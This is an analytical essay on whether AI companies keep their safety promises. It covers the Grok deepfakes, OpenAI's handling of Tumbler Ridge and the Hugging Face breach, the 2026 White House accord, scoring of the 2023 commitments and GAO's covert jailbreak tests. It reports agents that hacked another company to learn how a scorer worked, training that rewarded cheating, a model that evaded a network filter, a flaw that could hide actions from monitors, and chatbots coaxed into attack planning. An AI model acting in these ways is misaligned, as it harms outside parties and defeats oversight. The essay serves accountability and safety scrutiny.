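X's first public response came in early January, when its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing a user may deter others, but it happens after Grok has made the image. Ofcom opened its investigation into X the same month.

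xAI also restricted Grok's image editing, but the problem persisted. Reuters found Grok still generating sexualised images of people, even when the user explicitly said that the subject had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit images still on the platform. Those are two separate failures. A company can stop its system from making new images and still leave the old ones online.

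In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the person early, but the ban was a mild measure and did not keep them off ChatGPT.

OpenAI was slow to detect the Hugging Face attack but disclosed its part soon after discovering it. The attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken in and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An OpenAI security alert on July 19 led staff to the agents. Staff connected them to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed the connection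 on July 21.

That first statement, from OpenAI (2026), had the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which is too positive a description of one company's models attacking another company. But an incomplete early statement is better than a complete one five weeks later if the company corrects it, and OpenAI kept updating this one. By the end of July it had disclosed that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). It published the technical report it had promised on August 26.

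By late October, as it reviewed its agents' other activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What they changed

By October 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had blocked UK users of its standalone Grok service from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content, and had stopped companion chatbots such as "Ani" from holding sexually explicit conversations, CNA reported. The first restriction applies only to users in the UK, so it would not stop someone in another country from making a pornographic image of a person in Britain. That person's protection depends on Grok's other safeguards.

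Since Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has had mental health and behavioural specialists help review difficult accounts. It has also revised its criteria for calling the police to allow for users who may not mention the target, means or timing of an attack, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

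O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the rules are good, because a company can always loosen a rule enough to cover a case it already knows about. It is still unclear how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new rules, and how many of those belong to dangerous people. OpenAI could apply the old and new rules to the same set of past flagged accounts and publish how many it would report under each. It could also publish how often banned users open new accounts.

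OpenAI had not been monitoring models' written reasoning in the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, it extended this monitoring, which it now requires for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

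OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect the same kinds of behaviour. Although replaying the incident is a fair check that the fix works on the original problem, it is a poor guide to how well the monitors will detect new ones.

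In a new incident on September 20, a model in training got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an expected automatic stop failed and caused confusion, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Detection had improved from days to minutes, but stopping the model had become the weak step, taking far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most severe alerts.

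OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It restarted on October 1, after fixing flaws that its own agents had found in break-out tests. In November it introduced a system called Control Room, which can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system addresses part of what went wrong in September because it does not rely on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism. But the 35 seconds do not include the delay before a person or an automatic system gives the order, which also needs measuring.

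According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not specify the improvements needed. Without a stated standard, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI restores access because the safeguards have improved or because the restriction has become inconvenient.

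### Who confirmed the changes

The Tumbler Ridge promises have the least outside confirmation. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in February that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying them out, BetaKit reported. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province is a party to the dispute, so its allegation does not settle the matter. But OpenAI could do much to answer it by publishing the date each change took effect and letting an outsider inspect the new referral process.

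The Grok case depends less on the company's goodwill because a regulator, Ofcom, can demand information. During its investigation, Ofcom discovered that some X users could still see age-restricted pornography without proving they were adults. X changed its service in response. As of mid-October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had complied with its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content.

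Ofcom's work on another part of X shows why outsiders should check more than response times, since a company can review every report promptly and still make the wrong decision. In May, X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures, which Ofcom (2026) announced in October, met those targets. Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal material, and planned to check the figures against its own tests.

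OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of unpaid work on OpenAI's premises, during which the reviewers interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. This is far better evidence than a company's own summary. The reviewers could establish, for example, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

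The review did not confirm OpenAI's repairs. The agreement excluded from the review the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach and the planned remedies. OpenAI also chose the dates the review would cover and could remove non-public information, although the reviewers could indicate whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI could truthfully say that "independent experts investigated", but readers could easily take this to mean that the experts had approved the fixes.

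The review was also limited because the transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. However, they traced messages and checked samples by hand, which makes the main findings more credible than the individual anecdotes.

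In October, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the patches. OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

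### What an incident report should contain

METR has published a list of questions that an investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The questions include which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and whether the agent tried to deceive people. The investigation should also trace the behaviour to the training that produced it and establish whether the planned fixes address that cause. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

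OpenAI's August report answers much of this list. The company disclosed the missed warnings and identified the safeguards it had left out of the evaluations. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating in elaborate ways, which may have made the attack more likely. Companies rarely admit this kind of thing in press statements. But the outside review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

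Forlini noticed that the report also lacked the exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled that gap by finding that OpenAI had told each agent to use one specific vulnerability and warned it that other approaches would fail. Without that detail, a reader might suppose that OpenAI had told its agents to win by any means.

METR's questions are about agents, so a report on an incident involving a person should answer other questions. For an account like Van Rootselaar's, the company should report what its reviewers believed at the time, which rule they applied, who made the final decision and whether anyone objected. It should also disclose whether the user came back after the ban. For Grok's images, it would be useful to know how many images users made, how many X removed, and how long the people in them waited after asking for removal. X could publish all three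 figures without identifying anyone.

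## Checking promises against the public record

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know who will do what, by when, and what evidence will show that they did it. X's promise to Ofcom about suspected terrorist and hate content meets this standard. It names the company, the task (reviewing users' reports) and the time limits, and Ofcom receives quarterly figures. This allowed Ofcom to say in October that X had met its targets.

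Most AI safety promises lack at least one of these parts, but a reader can often supply it and ask the company to accept the stricter version:

| Promise | What is missing | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will get better at detecting banned users who return | A date and a measure | By June 30, 2027, OpenAI will publish how many banned users it found on new accounts and how long those accounts had been active |
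| OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 | The contents | The report will give the number of flagged accounts, human reviews and police referrals in 2026 |
| Companies will prioritise research on societal risks (2023) | A date, a measure and any evidence | Each company will publish its annual spending on this research, and the number of staff who work on it |

OpenAI can hardly break the first promise as it stands, because any improvement on any date would satisfy it.

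Companies edit their policies, so anyone checking a promise should first save a dated copy of the wording. One sentence may contain several promises, and each needs its own verdict: kept, broken, not yet due, or impossible to judge because the company has published too little. The last verdict is common, and it is easy to mistake such a promise for a broken one.

### The White House accord of September 2026

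On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

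The accord has four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces almost in full. The last column below lists evidence that a company could publish for each layer, though the accord does not require any of it.

| Layer | What the company should do | Evidence it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | The activities it monitors, any gaps, and the number of unauthorised actions |
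| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's powers, the faults it found and the time each repair took |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The auditor's name, access, criteria and conclusions |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | The members' names, the dates of their meetings and any faults still open |

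The internal controls improve on the 2023 list in one way. They apply during training as well as after release, so they cover the kind of failure that led to the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack.

But the signatories introduce the four layers by writing that they "believe" each company "should" implement them. Connor Martin is a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates security agreements with companies involved in foreign investments. He writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove such a statement false. He finds the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

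Martin's reading is slightly too harsh. The accord closes with a statement that the controls and audits are critical and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that refused to work with an auditor would have trouble reconciling its refusal with the commitment it signed. But the statement has no deadline, so a company that still had no auditor in 2028 could say it remained committed.

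The promise to meet is firmer, but the companies may find it risky to keep. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's late-October summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Martin thinks Trump's signature could be read as a sign that federal antitrust officials would not act against the companies. But that would give them little protection from private lawsuits, which do not need the administration's support.

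### Effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable

The law required the CFIUS agreements that Martin's team negotiated to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He suggests holding the accord to the same standard, although it was never meant to be a CFIUS agreement. The comparison is useful because a promise can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

Parts of the accord would probably reduce the danger if the companies followed them. OpenAI's staff missed or misread several warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and a separate team with the power to check the monitoring might have connected them, depending on how the company set it up. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who points out that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them.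 One company could call its controls robust because they send an alert within a minute, and another because staff read a sample of the logs each month.

The accord is also poorly suited to some harms. The dangers it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking. The phrase "areas like" leaves room for others, but a company could implement all four layers without testing how its chatbot talks to someone who wants to stop taking epilepsy medication.

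Whether the accord can be verified depends mostly on the external auditor, including who picks and pays them. An auditor with good access could establish facts that no outsider can see. But under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no single testing method and creates no common, government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore both announce that they had passed an audit, even if one auditor had tested the safeguards for months and the other had just read the company's description of them.

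The easiest clause to test says the companies are supposed to *ensure* that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This describes a result instead of a procedure, so any of the six companies falls short if its agent breaks into another organisation's computers after September 29, however good its controls looked on paper. The victim may also notice the break-in, so the evidence does not depend entirely on the company.

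Monitoring the accord would require someone to keep checking after the signing. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name a person to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by four senior officials, which has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report could include a review of the six companies' controls, but its announced subject does not require one.

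Enforceability is the accord's weakest point. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Martin finds nothing in it that legally requires signatories to change their behaviour. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said in an interview that Nautilus quotes that companies can define safety on their own terms and that the accord sets out no consequences for a breach.

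The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to hold companies to their promises. It can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises something and then doesn't do it may be deceiving its customers. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI projects at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and formerly led responsible AI policy at Google, describes this route in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). Deception is harder to show when the promise is vague, as when a company says it believes it should have an auditor rather than "our auditor will report by March." The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. He could still bring a case, but his two roles may conflict.

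Mehta expects companies to comply largely for other reasons. They want customers to trust them at a time when polls show widespread scepticism about AI, and he says many of their employees are sincerely worried. Both incentives are real, but they are strongest for failures that customers will hear about, and customers are unlikely to hear about a badly staffed internal checking team.

### What the signatories have done since

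The accord has no baseline, so it is hard to attribute any progress to it. Several of the companies already had parts of the four layers. For example, OpenAI had its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic had a review process for its Risk Reports. A company could therefore describe its existing arrangements under four new headings and appear to have made progress without changing anything.

OpenAI has the most visible record since September 29, and it has done some of what the accord asks. It agreed to longer assessments by four outside evaluators, which fits the accord's provision for external auditors. In November it introduced Control Room, its system for halting research workloads quickly, and said that it would train frontier models without live internet access. Both are internal controls on the kind of hacking that the accord describes. But OpenAI would probably have done much of this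 without the accord, because it was already repairing its systems after the Hugging Face attack, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had committed to embedded outside evaluators two weeks before the signing.

Google could have shown its controls at work when it released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October, but its reported statement included no test results. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement whether the controls are good or poor.

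For Meta, Nvidia and xAI, the quickest things to look for are the name of an external auditor and the members of the board committee. A company can disclose both in a sentence without helping an attacker or a competitor. If a company hasn't disclosed them, the correct verdict for now is "no public evidence", because the accord sets no deadline for the work.

The signatories could fix this themselves. Researchers who studied the 2023 commitments recommended that companies publicly report, six months after making a promise, what they had done about each part of it. For the accord, that would mean six reports by March 29, 2027. Each should separate what the company already did before signing from what it has added since.

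### How the 2023 commitments scored

The study behind that recommendation, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), remains the most thorough attempt to compare a set of AI promises with the public record. It covers 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 short excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no *indicator*. A company got 1 if its own public documents showed it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. This produced 480 scores across 16 companies. The team read blog posts, technical reports, policies and system documentation published by December 31, 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. It did not count leaks, journalism or other people's tests. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked at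 the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. The original wording was a major cause of the disagreements. Since two careful people with the same documents disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, a company and its critics are likely to disagree as well.

For example, one indicator covered the companies' promise, under the seventh commitment, to empower their "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To score the point, a company had to identify such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both.

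Google and Inflection received the point because their documents showed that they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other fourteen companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received 0.

OpenAI had staff doing this kind of work, including those who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account in 2025. It scored 0 because the researchers found no document from before 2025 that showed enough about such a team's resources or authority. Google could score 1 without its team ever having stopped a launch. When OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the company released it anyway. A policy that gave such testers authority would have earned the point, but readers would still need to know what happened when someone used that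 authority.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 4 out of 30, or 13%. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Apple's position is partly a result of the scoring. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the companies did not make models that produce either, and they generally received these points automatically. Apple did make such models and scored 0 on all four indicators. Together the four are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple scored in total. Apple also had only five months to publish anything, compared with more than fifteen for the others.

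The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights against theft. The study's summary gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has 0 out of 3 points in one place and 3 out of 3 in another. The companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%) without Palantir's 3, and 11 (23%) with them. The study's statements that 11 companies got no points and that none got full marks fit the lower figure, but some of its other averages count Palantir's points. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

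These results are worrying because a stolen model comes without most of its safeguards, but they are not evidence that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and that some of the 16 companies barely develop their own models. They also observe that every security indicator was publicly satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

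The scores are better understood as a measure of disclosure than of safety, because the study used only what companies published about themselves. A company could raise its score by describing something it had been doing for years. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes reports on safety practice, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. They may well be safer companies, but they are also large, closely watched developers with staff who write such disclosures.

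A company can score well even while undermining its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps without subtracting points for contradictory ones. This was a reasonable way to score such a vague promise, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many people a company harmed or protected.

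Companies tend to assess themselves more generously than the researchers do. Meta counted its public model documentation as fulfilling its promise to share information with governments and other companies, but the researchers wanted more than publication. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Both companies had done something useful that did not quite match their promise, which a reader would notice only by comparing the promise with the company's account.

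### When keeping a promise became expensive

A company gives up little by publishing a capability report, but it can lose customers, investors and its place in the market by keeping a promise to stop developing a model. Pause commitments are therefore a much harder test, and they are the promises that companies have most clearly weakened.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that general promise. Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. The company also argued that the science of evaluation had not produced clear answers about when a model crosses a threshold,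 that governments had been slow to act, and that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. Keeping that promise had since become far more expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2025, to $4.6 billion, while it made an operating loss of $8 billion, according to figures Martin cites from its leaked share prospectus. A long pause in 2026 would have threatened a business that depended on rapid growth. This is what one would expect to see if money decided the matter, though it doesn't prove that it did.

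Anthropic made the change openly, with a new version number and published reasons, so anyone can compare the two texts. That is much better than quietly ignoring the old one. But the practical result is similar for someone relying on the promise, because Anthropic removed the commitment before it had required the company to stop.

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down until safeguards caught up. He argued that the most effective way to do this would be to regulate all the frontier companies in the United States. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it objected to stopping alone. The AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that the accord Amodei signed about two weeks after his call contains nothing about slowing down. Of the items debated that month, slowing down would have burdened the signatories most.

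In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

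For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public material and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and none of the three had answered the survey. Their grades may partly reflect a lack of disclosure, as a score of 0 does in the study by Wang and colleagues. Mistral also objects that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

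The institute and several of its reviewers hold strong views about the dangers of AI, so another panel might have given higher grades. That matters less for the finding about pause commitments, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's standard would still depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

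Changes in wording are easier to document than breaches. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, tracks edits to AI companies' published safety policies, and in February 2026 it alleged a breach. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for such a model against *misalignment*, meaning the model acting deceptively or against its developer's wishes. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. A California law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the watchdog argued that OpenAI had also broken the law.

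OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those extra safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to pursue goals over long periods without supervision. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. But it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

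That admission weakens both sides' cases. The sentence is too unclear for The Midas Project to show a clear breach, or for OpenAI to show that the public would have read it the company's way before the release. OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level, but accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short on autonomy. Had it been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own interpretation.

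OpenAI could have prevented much of this dispute by stating in the framework which tests would establish long-range autonomy and what score would be high enough. Readers could then have checked the published results against that rule on the day of the release.

The same companies have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, paused training of its most capable models in the autumn, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic took a different kind of risk, which a company that cared only about revenue would probably have avoided. At about the time it loosened its pause commitment, it refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a federal ban on its technology followed.

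These decisions are strong evidence that voluntary restraint sometimes happens, but weaker evidence that published promises produce it. The best case for the promises is the 27-day delay of GPT-6 Astra, which followed from a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. By contrast, OpenAI's stated reasons for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule concerned the model's respect for permission and the honesty of its reports, and none of the published thresholds covered either. If OpenAI had released that model on schedule, an outsider checking its framework line by line might have found no broken promise.

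## Testing released products without the developer's help

Published documents cover only what a company chooses to disclose. An outsider can also open an ordinary account, ask the product for something harmful and see how it responds. This tests the refusals, filters, age settings and account checks together, as any other user would encounter them, whereas a developer may test the model without some of them.

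If the tester gets dangerous information, the safeguards have failed at least once in realistic use, and the developer can't blame the failure on the tester having special access. But the tester can't see why the safeguards failed. The model may have misjudged the request, a classifier may have missed it, or the company may have configured the product badly. Evaluators with inside access have a better chance of telling these causes apart. The tester also can't measure how often the same failure happens across all users, because only the company has those conversations. A tester who gets nothing harmful learns fairly little, because the product may still fail rarely or in response to a method nobody tried.

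### How GAO tested four platforms

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report on the covert tests of spring 2026, describes how GAO tested the four most used platforms as of April. GAO worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers. Random assignment kept the investigators from giving the harder task to a company they distrusted, but four platforms were too few for it to make the comparison between them fair.

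The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The secrecy makes the results more credible, because a company that recognised a tester's account could watch it more closely than other accounts.

The investigators needed less than 12 hours on each platform to get past the initial refusals and obtain usable information. They checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction. It was assessing whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

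The answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said that the two platforms in the mass-casualty scenario were "free of hallucinations", according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). That seems slightly too strong, because only those two platforms proposed exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, which a bomb squad commander had reviewed.

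GAO also recorded how the platforms responded to suspicious exchanges. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did so as a safety measure or because of an error. The companies could probably find out quickly from their logs. The difference matters less to the public, because an attacker could have copied the answers before they disappeared.

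GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18. The report made no recommendations because GAO normally reviews government bodies, and these were private products.

### What the companies objected to

Google and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had tested older models. It tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra more than two months before the report came out. The objection is correct, so the results do not measure the products on sale in November. But people were using the older models in the spring, and the companies said then, too, that they had safeguards. A developer that replaces its models every few months can make this objection to almost any careful outside test, because testing, checking and writing also take months.

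All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them.

OpenAI ran this test itself, and GAO did not verify it. A replay is also easier to pass than a new attack, because the investigators had chosen their prompts in response to the old model's answers and would have changed course when Astra refused. The replay is decent evidence that OpenAI has blocked the specific methods GAO used, but weak evidence that the same investigators would fail if they spent another 12 hours on the new model.

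Only three of ChatGPT's 325 responses, under 1%, fell short of OpenAI's standards, yet GAO still obtained information that it considered usable in an attack. Those three responses may have contained everything that mattered, or some of the other 322 may have been acceptable individually but dangerous together. OpenAI graded single responses and GAO graded the plan, so a company can do well by OpenAI's measure and still fail GAO's.

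Walsh described a similar conversation with one of the companies, which he did not name. Its representatives had reviewed more than 300 prompts and found that about a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh agreed that this almost showed off the safeguards, but said GAO had still got what it wanted.

Anthropic objected that there were too few trials, and GAO agreed. Some arithmetic shows how much four trials can prove. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts succeed is *pⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the usual lower bound on the success rate:

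*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With one successful attempt per platform, the lower bound on the success rate is 5%, so GAO's result for any single platform is compatible with a safeguard that would have stopped 19 out of 20 such attempts. Treating the four attempts as trials of the same thing raises the bound to about 47%, but the platforms and tasks differed enough to make that generous. Each attempt also took a persistent team hours of work, so these figures don't describe a user who types one alarming question and gives up.

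### The missing comparison with a search engine

Anthropic also complained that GAO had not measured *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Someone using a search engine and library books might have assembled much the same plan.

GAO partly conceded this, writing that the details were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). But it maintained that the platforms had produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and that they could raise ideas that basic research would not readily find. When Anthropic asked for a comparison, GAO replied that one would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. "Weeks or months" is therefore GAO's estimate. It may be a good one, since the investigators know how long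 research takes, but nobody timed a second team working without AI.

Readers need a comparison with what is available elsewhere to judge whether AI has made attacks more likely, but not to judge whether the safeguards work. GAO's tests can't replace that comparison. Google's policy, for example, prohibits users from generating outputs that enable dangerous activities, and doesn't mention whether the same material is available elsewhere. If a platform is supposed to refuse a request and a tester gets the answer, the safeguard has failed, even if the tester could have found the answer in another source.

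The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from which source. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That reply answers whether ChatGPT gave harmful help, but not how much of the plan it contributed, and GAO has withheld the prompts that might settle that question.

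SpaceXAI moderates different accounts differently, and it told GAO that the paid, US-based accounts used in the tests counted as lower risk than free or foreign ones. A free account might therefore have faced stricter controls. This doesn't excuse the result, because an attacker can also pay for a subscription, but a finding that Grok refused or complied is incomplete without the account type.

### Ten chatbots and a simulated teenager

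The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study with CNN in March 2026. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The chatbots were three of the four that GAO later tested (all but Grok), Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI and two companion products, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack in the United States and the European Union, and the simulated users signalled an interest in violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

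CCDH reported that eight of the ten chatbots were regularly willing to help. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange, while Claude refused 68% of requests, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. My AI also refused most of the time, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the simulated attackers, Engadget reported.

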